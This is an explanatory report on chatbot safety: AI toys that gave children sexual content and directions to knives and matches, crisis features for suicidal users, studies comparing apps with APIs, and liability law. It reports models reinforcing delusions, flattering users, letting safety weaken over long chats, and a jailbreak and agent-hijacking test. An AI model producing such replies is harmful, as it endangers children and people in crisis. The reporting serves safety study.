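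In November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, included toys with AI chatbots in its yearly safety survey for the first time. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) warned that these toys could have disturbing conversations with children. The group tested four, and the worst was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, which talked at length about sex and told testers where to find knives and matches.

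FoloToy's AI toy bear, Kumma, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the report came out, but its own monitoring evidently hadn't stopped the toy before then. FoloToy withdrew the bear for a safety audit.

The suspension was short. Before the end of the month, the technology news site Futurism found that Kumma was back on sale and that its web portal, where customers could choose the model that powered the bear, offered two versions of GPT-5.1. Two children with identical toys might therefore have been talking to different models.

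*Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, a December 2025 news report, notes that in a new test the Kumma bear no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks. In PIRG's 2026 tests, it cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long. Newer models may have helped, or FoloToy may have written better instructions and filters. PIRG tested the finished toy, so its results can't show which change was responsible. They do show that a general-purpose model can power a much safer toy than the first Kumma, and that it took public embarrassment to bring about the improvement.

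### Other toys, and how easily makers get a model

The December 2025 report also covered the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, whose advertising named GPT-4o mini as its model. The bunny gave sexually explicit answers, and Alilo promised a rigorous review. PIRG retested the bunny in 2026 and got similar results, including advice on "safe words" and instructions for finding bleach. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), the company markets the bunny for children as young as three.

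In separate tests of toys, Common Sense Media (2026) judged 27% of outputs inappropriate for children, although every product had some protection on sensitive topics. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) describes an exchange in which a tester posing as a child asked the Miko 3 robot for a good place to jump from. The robot suggested "Your roof or a window" and added a reminder to be safe. Testers chose questions likely to cause trouble, so the rate in ordinary play is probably far lower, but even one answer like the Miko 3's could lead to a child being hurt.

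In March 2026, PIRG looked at how toymakers get access to AI models. It found more than 20 toys whose makers claimed to use OpenAI's models, though such claims don't prove which model a toy uses. PIRG then signed up as a developer with five companies. As Futurism's *Model Behavior* reports, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors.

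NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that PIRG built a chatbot that acted as a children's teddy bear on the platforms of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, taking less than 15 minutes on each. Neither Anthropic's question nor Google's ban on products for minors stopped PIRG from building a prototype, although a test bot with no real users might not have attracted the scrutiny that a popular toy would.

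PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 report, and both the Alilo bunny and the GoLabs AI Panda performed badly. The Panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives and step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on. PIRG had seen the same problem the year before in chats with Kumma that lasted up to an hour. A maker that tests a toy only with single questions would miss this problem, and a child who treats the toy as a friend is likely to have long conversations with it.

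Some of the failures had nothing to do with the language model, so better training by OpenAI or Google wouldn't fix them. Two toys listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on, and the Ropet robotic pet took photos of a researcher even in the "Minor Mode" that its maker says prevents this.

### Shops as the last check

Retailers acted more broadly than the developers had. NBC News had tested a plush cat, the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, and easily got it to describe gang rape and executions in graphic detail. Antipov (2026) reports in *Изнасилования, массовые казни и возрастной ценз от трех лет* that the cat uses ChatGPT and has a minimum age of three. Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had withdrawn toys flagged by the tests by late November.

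More than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. They had found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. Many listings promoted a toy for three-year-olds but gave its age range as 16 to 18, which suggests that some sellers knew about the age rules and worded their listings to avoid them. One plush bunny for ages three and up could connect to ChatGPT.

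Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports that Amazon removed toys from Miko, Curio, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo, Contixo and two other brands in early December. Fairplay, one of the groups behind the letter, said Amazon had missed a few. Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, reports that eBay had not done the same. Amazon now requires brands to get approval before they sell AI toys, but Fairplay complained that it was unclear how the approval would work.

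Approval will be harder to maintain for AI toys than for ordinary ones. A shop can check a doll for loose buttons once, because the doll doesn't change. The maker of an AI toy can switch to a cheaper model or rewrite the system prompt after the toy is sold, and the shop and the parents might not find out.

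## Help for users in crisis

Crisis features protect adults as well as teenagers, but most are built into the app rather than the model. Suppose someone who has just lost a job tells a chatbot that they don't see the point in going on. They might mean the job search, or they might be thinking about suicide.

Only a tiny share of users send messages like this, but that is still many people. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

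### What the consumer apps do

OpenAI's accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe five things that can happen when someone sends such a message in ChatGPT:

1. Software looks for signs of acute distress. If it finds them, it can pass the message to a different model.
2. The model replies. OpenAI trains its models to acknowledge the person's feelings, refuse to give instructions for self-harm and suggest a helpline, such as 988 in the US or Samaritans in the UK.
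3. A classifier checks the reply and blocks it if it goes against the model's safety training.
4. The app shows a "Help is available" message with details of a crisis line.
5. OpenAI may alert someone the user knows, if the user or a parent has set this up.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that some conversations showing acute distress would go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models work through the context for longer before they answer. After GPT-4o users reacted strongly, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch is temporary and applies to one message at a time (quoted in Willison, 2025). ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks, so someone who doesn't ask may not realise that a different model has answered.

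The alerts are newer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name one other adult, who has to accept the invitation. If OpenAI's software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up, without any of the chat. Parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's can also get alerts.

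An hour is too long in an emergency, so the feature can't replace an ambulance. As far as its published accounts show, OpenAI doesn't call one either. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said it might tell the police about an imminent threat to others, but was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a classifier that scans conversations on Claude.ai for possible suicidal thoughts, including fictional scenes about suicide. When it finds them, the app shows a banner with helplines from ThroughLine, whose directory covers more than 170 countries. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the banner comes from "a separate detection system", so it can appear even if the model misses the warning signs. The banner can also link to a safety plan (a short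 personal guide to getting through a crisis) from the nonprofit Koko. Once shown, the banner does not appear again for about two hours. Anthropic does not send conversations to the helplines or to Koko.

Google updated Gemini's suicide and self-harm safeguards in April 2026, while it faced lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm (KQED, *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*). *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a one-touch panel that lets users call, text or chat with a crisis line. Once the panel appears, the option to contact the crisis line stays visible for the rest of the conversation.

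A banner can appear on much weaker evidence than an alert, because the user can dismiss a mistaken banner with a click, while a mistaken alert could frighten a relative and embarrass the user. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. In a million messages, a detector that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would raise 450 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. Anthropic accepts false flags for its banner and says it would rather offer support that nobody needs than miss someone. OpenAI has people check flags before it contacts anyone.

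### How often the replies go wrong

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 and tested it on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on two older sets of hard cases. The share of replies that broke no policy rose from 87.4% to 93.3% where users expressed an intention to harm themselves, and from 80.5% to 89.0% where they wanted instructions.

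OpenAI also estimated that poor replies about suicide had fallen by 65% in real use. It didn't publish the rate before or after, so outsiders can't work out how many poor replies remained. Even the clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI on these and related topics agreed on whether a reply was good only 71% to 77% of the time.

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long conversations, so a model that first suggests a hotline might, many messages later, give an answer it should have refused. By October, OpenAI claimed over 95% reliability in a test of long conversations. It tested Astra with simulated users whose messages change in response to the model's replies, and counted every reply, not just the last one. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health. The cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6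 Luna, showed no significant change from their predecessors, so an operator who chooses one to save money shouldn't expect Astra's improvement.

Anthropic's published figures are for its late-2025 models:

| Test on suicide and self-harm | Opus 4.1 (older) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
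| Taking over a real conversation from an older model | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Each figure is the share of appropriate responses. A test that used only single messages would have made all three models look nearly perfect. The last row applies to any product that switches models mid-conversation, because the new model has to continue from what the old one said. In this test, the results of switching depended heavily on which model took over.

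Anthropic ran these tests without the Claude app's system prompt, so the scores reflect the behavior an operator starts with more closely than the behavior the app's users see. Google gave no error rates when it announced the changes to Gemini.

### The same message through the API

The person who lost their job still gets the model's trained reply when using an operator's career-advice app. OpenAI says that its models' practice of referring people to helplines is "built into model behavior". Anthropic uses ThroughLine's advice in training, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude*, so that part of ThroughLine's help also reaches API users.

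The reply may still be weaker than in the app. The Claude app's system prompt includes guidance on sensitive conversations, but an API request doesn't contain that guidance unless the operator adds it. Anthropic publishes the app's prompts, so the operator can copy it. The model may also not know which country the user is in, and could suggest an American helpline to someone in Britain. An operator can prevent that by putting the country, or the right helpline, in the prompt.

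On Azure, a user in crisis might get an error message instead of a reply, because Microsoft's default filter can block a plain statement that someone wants to die. The operator then has to replace the error with a more helpful message.

The operator has to provide almost everything else:

| Step | Apps whose makers describe it | In an operator's product |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive reply | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | Comes with the model |
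| Helpline banner or panel | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | The operator has to detect the crisis and build the banner |
| Switch to a more careful model | ChatGPT | The operator has to choose the model and write the rule |
| Alert to a relative or friend | ChatGPT | The operator has to collect contacts and get consent |
| Human review before an alert | ChatGPT | The operator has to employ reviewers |

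None of the three companies explicitly says that its crisis detection runs only in its own app. Anthropic comes closest by saying its classifier is "on Claude.ai". OpenAI describes its features as part of ChatGPT, and Google writes about Gemini conversations without mentioning the Gemini API or Google Cloud. Operators should assume that the detection doesn't run outside those apps. Even if a company scanned API traffic for signs of crisis, it couldn't show users a banner, because the operator controls the interface.

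Anthropic also has internal procedures for concerns from users or third parties, which include judging how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is. Someone worried about a friend who uses the career app would do better to contact the operator, since Anthropic may not know who the user is.

### Joining signals from several conversations

A user might tell ChatGPT on Monday that they have been thinking about ending their life, then start a new chat on Thursday and ask for help with a letter giving their dog to a friend. Thursday's request looks ordinary if the model has no access to Monday's chat.

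Safety context, the safeguard that OpenAI switched on for some of Astra's tests, is meant to close this gap. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains how such a system works in ChatGPT. A model trained for safety work writes a short factual note, called a safety summary, about Monday's conversation. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only when relevant to a serious safety concern. On Thursday, ChatGPT can read the note along with the request, and OpenAI has trained it to respond more carefully when it does.

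In tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, the combined changes increased safe responses across several conversations by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates. If the 39% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 50% to about 70% or from 70% to about 97%. In the first case, far more people would still get a poor reply. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some apparently contained mistakes. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat a novelist as a person at risk, although OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes.

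To carry a note about a user's suicidal thoughts from one conversation to a later one, a system must link both conversations to the same person and store the note in between. A ChatGPT account allows both. On the API, OpenAI may be unable to link the conversations unless the operator sends a stable safety identifier. Storing the note also conflicts with zero data retention, because the customer has asked OpenAI not to keep such information. On Azure, OpenAI receives neither conversation, so Microsoft would have to write and store the notes.

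An operator with user accounts could still provide safety context outside ChatGPT by writing its own notes, storing them and adding them to the prompt. Astra would probably make some use of them, but OpenAI hasn't published a test with notes written by operators. The operator would also hold very sensitive health information and have to decide who may read it and when to delete it.

Recognizing warning signs within one conversation is easier to carry over to the API than recognizing them across separate conversations. OpenAI reports a 50% improvement in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model needs no stored notes for this if the operator sends it the whole conversation. If operators cut old messages to save money, the model may miss warning signs in those messages.

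### How long GPT-4o stayed available on each route

The routes can differ widely when a developer withdraws a model, as with GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 arrived, and brought it back after paying users said they preferred its warmth. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13. It explained that newer models now had the qualities those users liked, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

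OpenAI didn't give safety as a reason in that announcement, although clinicians in the October 2025 tests had found that the new GPT-5 model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in hard conversations about self-harm and suicide.

"In the API, there are no changes at this time," OpenAI added. It had already told developers in November 2025 that it would shut down chatgpt-4o-latest, the API's counterpart to the model in ChatGPT. At that point, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, a spokesperson stressed that the decision did not affect ChatGPT. Other versions lasted much longer:

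| Route | Last date for GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary chats | February 13, 2026 |
| ChatGPT, custom GPTs for business and education customers | April 3, 2026 |
| OpenAI API, chatgpt-4o-latest | February 17, 2026 |
| OpenAI API, May 2024 version | Scheduled for October 23, 2026 |
| OpenAI API, later text versions | No date set by early August 2026 |
| Azure, main versions | Scheduled for October 1, 2026 |
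| Azure, versions customers had trained further | Scheduled for October 1, 2027 |

The business date comes from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and the API dates come from its *Deprecations*. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, so the later versions are probably still running in December 2026. OpenAI may also sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

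Microsoft published the October dates for Azure in its June schedule. Some customers lost access sooner because Microsoft ended one common type of deployment for the two oldest versions on March 31. Even so, Azure customers could use some form of GPT-4o for more than seven months after it left ordinary ChatGPT chats. A company that trained its own copy further can use that copy until next autumn.

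Operators have good reasons to want more time with an older model, since a new one can break their software. But from September 2025, ChatGPT could move a distressed GPT-4o user to a more careful model. Operators' users kept access to GPT-4o longest, but they were the least likely to have this protection, because each operator had to build a similar switch itself.

### Should operators build their own crisis features?

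Clinical services have the strongest case for handling crises themselves. A mental health clinic may already have a duty clinician, the patient's address and an agreed emergency plan. A banner from Anthropic telling the patient to call someone who doesn't know them could conflict with that plan, and an alert from OpenAI on top of the clinic's own could send two people to the patient's home with different information. The clinic may also have promised its patients that no outside company will read what they write.

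Some products need conversations about suicide to continue without interruption. Google is helping to add Gemini to ReflexAI's software, which trains helpline staff and volunteers with simulated conversations. A simulated caller has to sound like someone in danger, so a compulsory helpline panel would appear in nearly every exercise. Developers also can't alert a relative when they know an end user only by an ID code.

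Most operators aren't clinics, though. The makers of the career app probably never planned for a suicidal user. If their users resembled ChatGPT's, an app with 2,000 weekly users would have about three people a week showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The makers might never find out, because they don't read the conversations and the model doesn't alert them. They would also struggle to build a good detector. OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians for its October 2025 update, and its classifiers had still sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

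The clinic's objections apply mainly to features that act on their own, such as a compulsory banner or a message to a relative. They don't apply to a signal that the developer sends to the operator along with the model's reply, because the operator decides what to do with it. OpenAI already alerts operators when an Astra agent seems to have gone beyond its instructions, so it could presumably also alert them when a user seems to be in danger. If the signal were on by default, the clinic could turn it off, and the career app would have it even if no one there had thought to ask for it.

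## Tests that compare the same model on different routes

A tester can measure how much the access route changes a model's behaviour by sending the same prompts through the consumer app and the API and comparing the answers, but few do. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or side with them too readily. Of those studies, 96% mainly used APIs to test models, and only one compared an API with an app.

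At least nine tests from 2025 and 2026 used the same questions on a named model through both routes. xAI ran one and outside researchers ran the other eight. None focuses on election answers, image generation or replies to suicidal users, and none compares cloud platforms with each other.

### xAI's two columns for Grok 4

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on August 20, 2025, has one column of scores for "Grok 4 API" and another for "Grok 4 Web", the version in xAI's consumer apps.

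| Test | Grok 4 API | Grok 4 Web |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Same, with a jailbreak in the user's message | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Same, with a jailbreak in the system prompt | 0.01 | No score |
| Harmful agent tasks answered | 0.14 | No score |
| Attempts to hijack an agent that succeeded | 0.02 | No score |
| Persuasion game won | 0.12 | No score |
| Finding mistakes in biology protocols | 0.47 | 0.44 |
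| Virology troubleshooting | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity knowledge | 0.79 | No score |
| Hacking challenges solved | 0.43 | No score |

Lower is safer in the first five rows. The other rows measure what the model can do, and xAI removed its safeguards for those tests.

xAI explains only one of the gaps in the Web column. People who use Grok on the web can't write their own system prompt, so they can't put a jailbreak there. xAI also measured dishonesty, political bias and sycophancy only on the API, although far more members of the public use the web version.

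The two routes are nearly identical on refusals. Because xAI rounds to two decimals, the 0.01 difference on jailbreaks could be anything from almost nothing to about 1.5 percentage points. Both scores depend on xAI's system prompt, which contains its refusal policy and, according to xAI, greatly reduces harmful answers. A company that hosted Grok 4 without that prompt couldn't expect the same scores.

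The largest difference is on the virology test, where the web version scored 11 points higher than the API. Safeguards can't explain this, because xAI had removed them. Different instructions or tools may have helped the web version on that test, but it did slightly worse than the API on the protocol test. xAI offers no explanation and doesn't report how many times it ran each test, so some of the difference may be chance.

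xAI dropped the split in its next two cards. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) instead compare a mode that reasons before answering with one that doesn't. The routes had also stopped getting the same model at the same time. VentureBeat reported that Grok 4.1 was at first available only in xAI's consumer apps, and that API customers then got "Fast" versions. With Grok 4.5 the order was reversed. SpaceXAI, as xAI now also calls itself, offered the model through its API and coding tools first and planned to add it to the consumer apps later. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* now lists Grok 4.7, so the two columns describe a model several versions old.

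### What a fair comparison has to hold constant

The most careful of the outside tests comes from Stanford University. Between March and May 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put questions from nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, five times on each route. A fair comparison has to deal with at least six things:

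- The model version should be the same. Wang and colleagues matched each app to the closest API name and sent each question by both routes within seconds, in case the developer updated one of them. They still couldn't confirm that the weights were identical.
- The system prompt can change a score on its own. When xAI added a short instruction to be truthful, Grok 4 Fast's rate of dishonest answers fell from 47% to 21%.
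- Tools give a model different material to work from. Wang and colleagues turned them off in ChatGPT and Claude, but in Gemini they could only ask the model not to search the web.
- Filter settings may differ by default. A tester who leaves Gemini's API filters at Off is comparing an unfiltered route with whatever Google runs in its app.
- A personal account can influence the answers, so Wang and colleagues used new accounts with memory off.
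- Each prompt needs several runs, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3 Instant the same questions about social bias several times, with web search off. Two answers from the API disagreed 8.9% of the time, two from ChatGPT disagreed 10%, and one from each route disagreed 13%. A tester who had asked each route only once would have attributed the full 13% to the difference in route, although most of that disagreement would have occurred anyway.

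Two of the nine studies didn't control for differences between users' accounts. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 11 psychological questionnaires to models through APIs, and had 15 volunteers give the same questionnaires to the chatbots they already used. The chatbots' answers partly tracked those of their users, so personalisation could account for any difference from the API. A 2025 study by Wang, Ho and Koyejo, which Encarnación and colleagues describe, also compared an API with people's logged-in sessions, but used only 13 prompts.

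If a tester gave both routes the same prompt, tools and filters, they would remove the safeguards whose effect they wanted to measure. To isolate a safeguard, someone has to switch it on and off while keeping everything else the same. OpenAI did this with Auto-review, but outsiders can't do it in ChatGPT.

Wang and colleagues found that models were on average 3.4 points more accurate through the API than through the app. They then added system prompts that people had published as the apps' own, to see whether the API would behave more like the app. For the five models they could test this way, the typical gap, counting differences in either direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the settings for randomness and reasoning didn't reliably close the gap either.

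Safeguards probably don't explain much of this gap. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower in ChatGPT than on the API in a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, and it isn't obvious why a safety filter would affect that task. It seems more likely that the app uses a different version of the model or adds some undisclosed step.

### Whether apps refuse more than APIs

In *Dual Standards* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues came closest to testing safeguards directly. During one week in October 2025, they put 100 sensitive statements about religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and crime to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by both routes. Judges decided which answer in each pair was more "moderated", which can mean a refusal, a warning or an evasive reply. The table shows each judge's counts out of 100 pairs.

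| Judge | Gemini, web more | Gemini, API more | ChatGPT, web more | ChatGPT, API more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

The figures that Lipphardt and colleagues report only weakly support their conclusion that the web versions are consistently more restrictive. The human judges saw almost no difference, and a split of six to four could easily be luck. A separate classifier, which rated each answer by itself, found the opposite for Gemini, labelling 89% of its API answers as moderated and 78% of its web answers. For ChatGPT, it labelled 26% of API answers and 86% of web answers as moderated. But ChatGPT's web answers were about twice as long, which leaves more room for caveats that a judge might count as moderation.

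The study has only one answer per route for each statement, so differences between routes could be due to chance. The researchers used default settings, so Gemini's adjustable filters may have been off on the API. That could explain some of the extra caution on the web, but the study gives no way to check.

Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, found a much clearer difference in refusals, though only for one claim. They asked models to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist argument about "genetic interests", which mainstream biology rejects. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the web but gave a score of 25 in all 20 runs through the API.

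The API ran at its least random setting and the web version didn't, but randomness can hardly explain such a clean split. Claude gave reasons for refusing, so the refusals probably came from the model rather than a filter. The Claude app's system prompt may have caused them. If so, this is the best evidence in the nine studies of an app adding protection that the API lacked. But the effect didn't last, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave a score on the web in February 2026. Models also don't always refuse less through an API. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 API runs.

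Grok's results show how quickly a comparison can go out of date. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast gave the claim an average of about 75 on the API and 72 on the web. By February 2026 the API average was still 75, but on the web the model answered 0 in 13 of 15 runs, and 40 and 42 in the other two. Scarso and colleagues think the zeros were more likely a malfunction than a new safeguard against pseudo-science, because they came without explanation and one run gave both 40 and 0.

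Encarnación and colleagues also looked for refusals, using 401 multiple-choice questions on bias and safety. They asked each question three times with web search and three times without it on each route, and only six of the 4,812 responses were refusals. From this they argue that a guardrail is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. But six refusals are too few to show how often asking again works, and multiple-choice questions are unlikely to prompt refusals.

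With search off, ChatGPT was slightly less accurate than the API on both sets of questions. With search on, it was more accurate on the safety questions, scoring 84.4% to the API's 80.6%. A tester who turned search on for only one route could have found either route more accurate.

### Long conversations and flattery

People who use a chatbot for hours may run into problems that single questions don't reveal. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) used another AI model to play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, divided equally between ChatGPT and the API, and two research assistants graded every reply.

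GPT-4o behaved much better in the app than on the API. In the app, it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often and showed just over half as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions. GPT-5 behaved better on the API, but the difference was smaller.

OpenAI announced in September 2025 that ChatGPT would pass distressed users to a more careful model, which could explain the GPT-4o result. The API tests took place in early October, so the timing fits. But Kirgis and colleagues couldn't see whether ChatGPT had switched models, and switching to a more careful model wouldn't explain why GPT-5 did worse in the app. The 40-fold figure may also rest on very few API referrals. With 280 replies per model and route, one referral through the API and 40 in the app would produce it.

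The results varied as much by date as by route. An earlier run of the same test in August found about ten times as much bad behaviour as good from GPT-5 on the API. By October, that ratio had roughly reversed under the same API name. If the researchers had tested the app in one month and the API in the other, they could have mistaken an update for a difference between routes.

Klem and Peters tested single replies instead of long conversations, and collected 57,000 of them. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers measured whether models validated the writer, softened criticism, accepted the writer's framing, or took the writer's side whichever party was telling the story. These are the combined rates of sycophancy:

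| Model | Consumer app | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

The main differences held up when the researchers repeated the app tests three times and made the API's responses less random, so chance probably doesn't explain them. Some of what they counted may be ordinary politeness. The last of the four measures is how often a model tells both sides of the same quarrel that they did nothing wrong, which is harder to excuse because the model is contradicting itself. DeepSeek did this in 82.3% of cases on the API but 43.0% in its app.

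Klem and Peters suspect that app prompts asking for warmth make three of the models more flattering, but their study design can't confirm this. If they are right, the apps, which have the most safeguards, also have instructions that make one kind of harm more likely. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to apologise to a friend may get worse advice than a developer who sends the same question to the API.

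### API results that stand in for the app

Most outside evidence still comes from APIs, but people often treat it as evidence about chatbots. Klem and Peters point to commentators who have concluded from such research that "AI chatbots are sycophants". That may well be true, but for three of the four models Klem and Peters tested, API results would have understated sycophancy in the app.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracks how OpenAI's API responds to material from Wikipedia and presents its GPT results as a way to assess "the ChatGPT web interface experience of moderation". Testing the API in place of the app is convenient, but the results can be misleading even when the API version is meant to represent ChatGPT. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI's documentation presents the two API versions they used as a way to evaluate the models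 in ChatGPT, but both behaved differently from the app.

Government testers often measure a model's capabilities with safeguards off, as xAI did for its biology scores, so the results don't show what an ordinary ChatGPT user could get the model to do. Some government tests do examine safeguards, including the US tests of Fable 5's cyber classifiers in June, but they don't compare the routes either.

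Practical obstacles help explain why so few researchers test the apps. Lipphardt and colleagues had to paste their prompts by hand after ChatGPT and Gemini blocked their automated browser. Wang and colleagues automated their tests but warn that the apps' terms of service may forbid it.

Those obstacles don't apply to comparisons between a developer's API and a cloud platform, since both accept automated requests. Such comparisons seem worthwhile. Scarso and colleagues first tried OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models through one API, but dropped it when scores obtained through it differed by up to 10 points from those obtained through the developers' own APIs. Kirgis and colleagues used OpenRouter for all their API conversations, so some of the difference they found may come from OpenRouter rather than OpenAI.

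Cloud customers mostly have to rely on the developer's test scores. Microsoft's *Grok-4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning* tells customers to run their own tests before using the model and refers them to xAI's model card for information on testing, although Microsoft requires extra safeguards on its own route. A company with accounts at both xAI and Microsoft could send the same few hundred prompts to each several times and see how much the answers differ.

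## Who must protect the end user under contracts and law

An operator is responsible for what its users receive, at least under its contract, even if it never runs such a comparison. AWS makes its customers responsible for everything they and their end users send to Bedrock and for the "content generated using" it.

Suppose the career-advice app runs Astra on Bedrock. The person who lost their job writes that they don't see the point in going on, and Astra's reply agrees. Four parties contributed to this exchange. The person typed the message, the app's makers wrote the system prompt, AWS ran the model and OpenAI trained it.

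The contracts put most of the responsibility on the app's makers, who accepted AWS's terms when they opened their account. The user accepted only the app's terms and probably has no contract with AWS or OpenAI that covers this conversation. If AWS suspects abuse, it contacts the makers, because they are the only customer it knows.

AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications* says the makers should acknowledge the report within 24 hours, investigate, fix the problem and tell AWS what they did. AWS gives them only a small sample of prompt IDs and asks them to look for a wider pattern in their logs. But logging on Bedrock is off by default, so makers who never turned it on may have no record of the conversation.

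This procedure also mainly deals with users who misuse the app. The person in the example broke no rule, so AWS's automated checks could easily miss one terrible reply to an innocent message. The makers might first hear of it from the person's family.

Responsibility is divided similarly on Azure. Microsoft reminds customers to configure safeguards and mentions their "regulatory obligations", so the operator must also work out what the law requires.

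### What a contract can't settle

A contract between AWS and the makers can decide which of them pays, but it can't take away the rights of a user who never signed it. An injured person, or their family, can try to sue every company in the chain.

In the closest American case so far, a mother sued Google and Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her case go ahead, including a claim that Google was liable as a component maker. She had alleged that Google helped build its models into the app. The judge had to assume at that stage that her allegations were true, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether they were liable.

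OpenAI would have a better defence in the career app's case because it may not know that the app exists, whereas Google had an unusually close relationship with Character.AI. The family would have to show that the model itself was defective, and OpenAI would probably reply that the app's makers had left out the safeguards it uses in ChatGPT.

Since January 2026, a company in California can't escape liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, whether it developed, modified or used the system. It can still argue that somebody else was at fault.

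European law is about to become more favourable to injured people. The EU's new product liability directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. An injured person can claim against the manufacturers of both a defective product and a defective component, which could include an AI model. Companies can't use a contract to exclude this liability. An app already on sale may stay under the older rules until its makers change it substantially.

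### Laws for chatbots and laws for models

Most of the newer AI laws apply either to the company that offers a chatbot or to the company that developed the model:

| Law | Who has to comply | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | The company offering the companion | Since November 5, 2025 |
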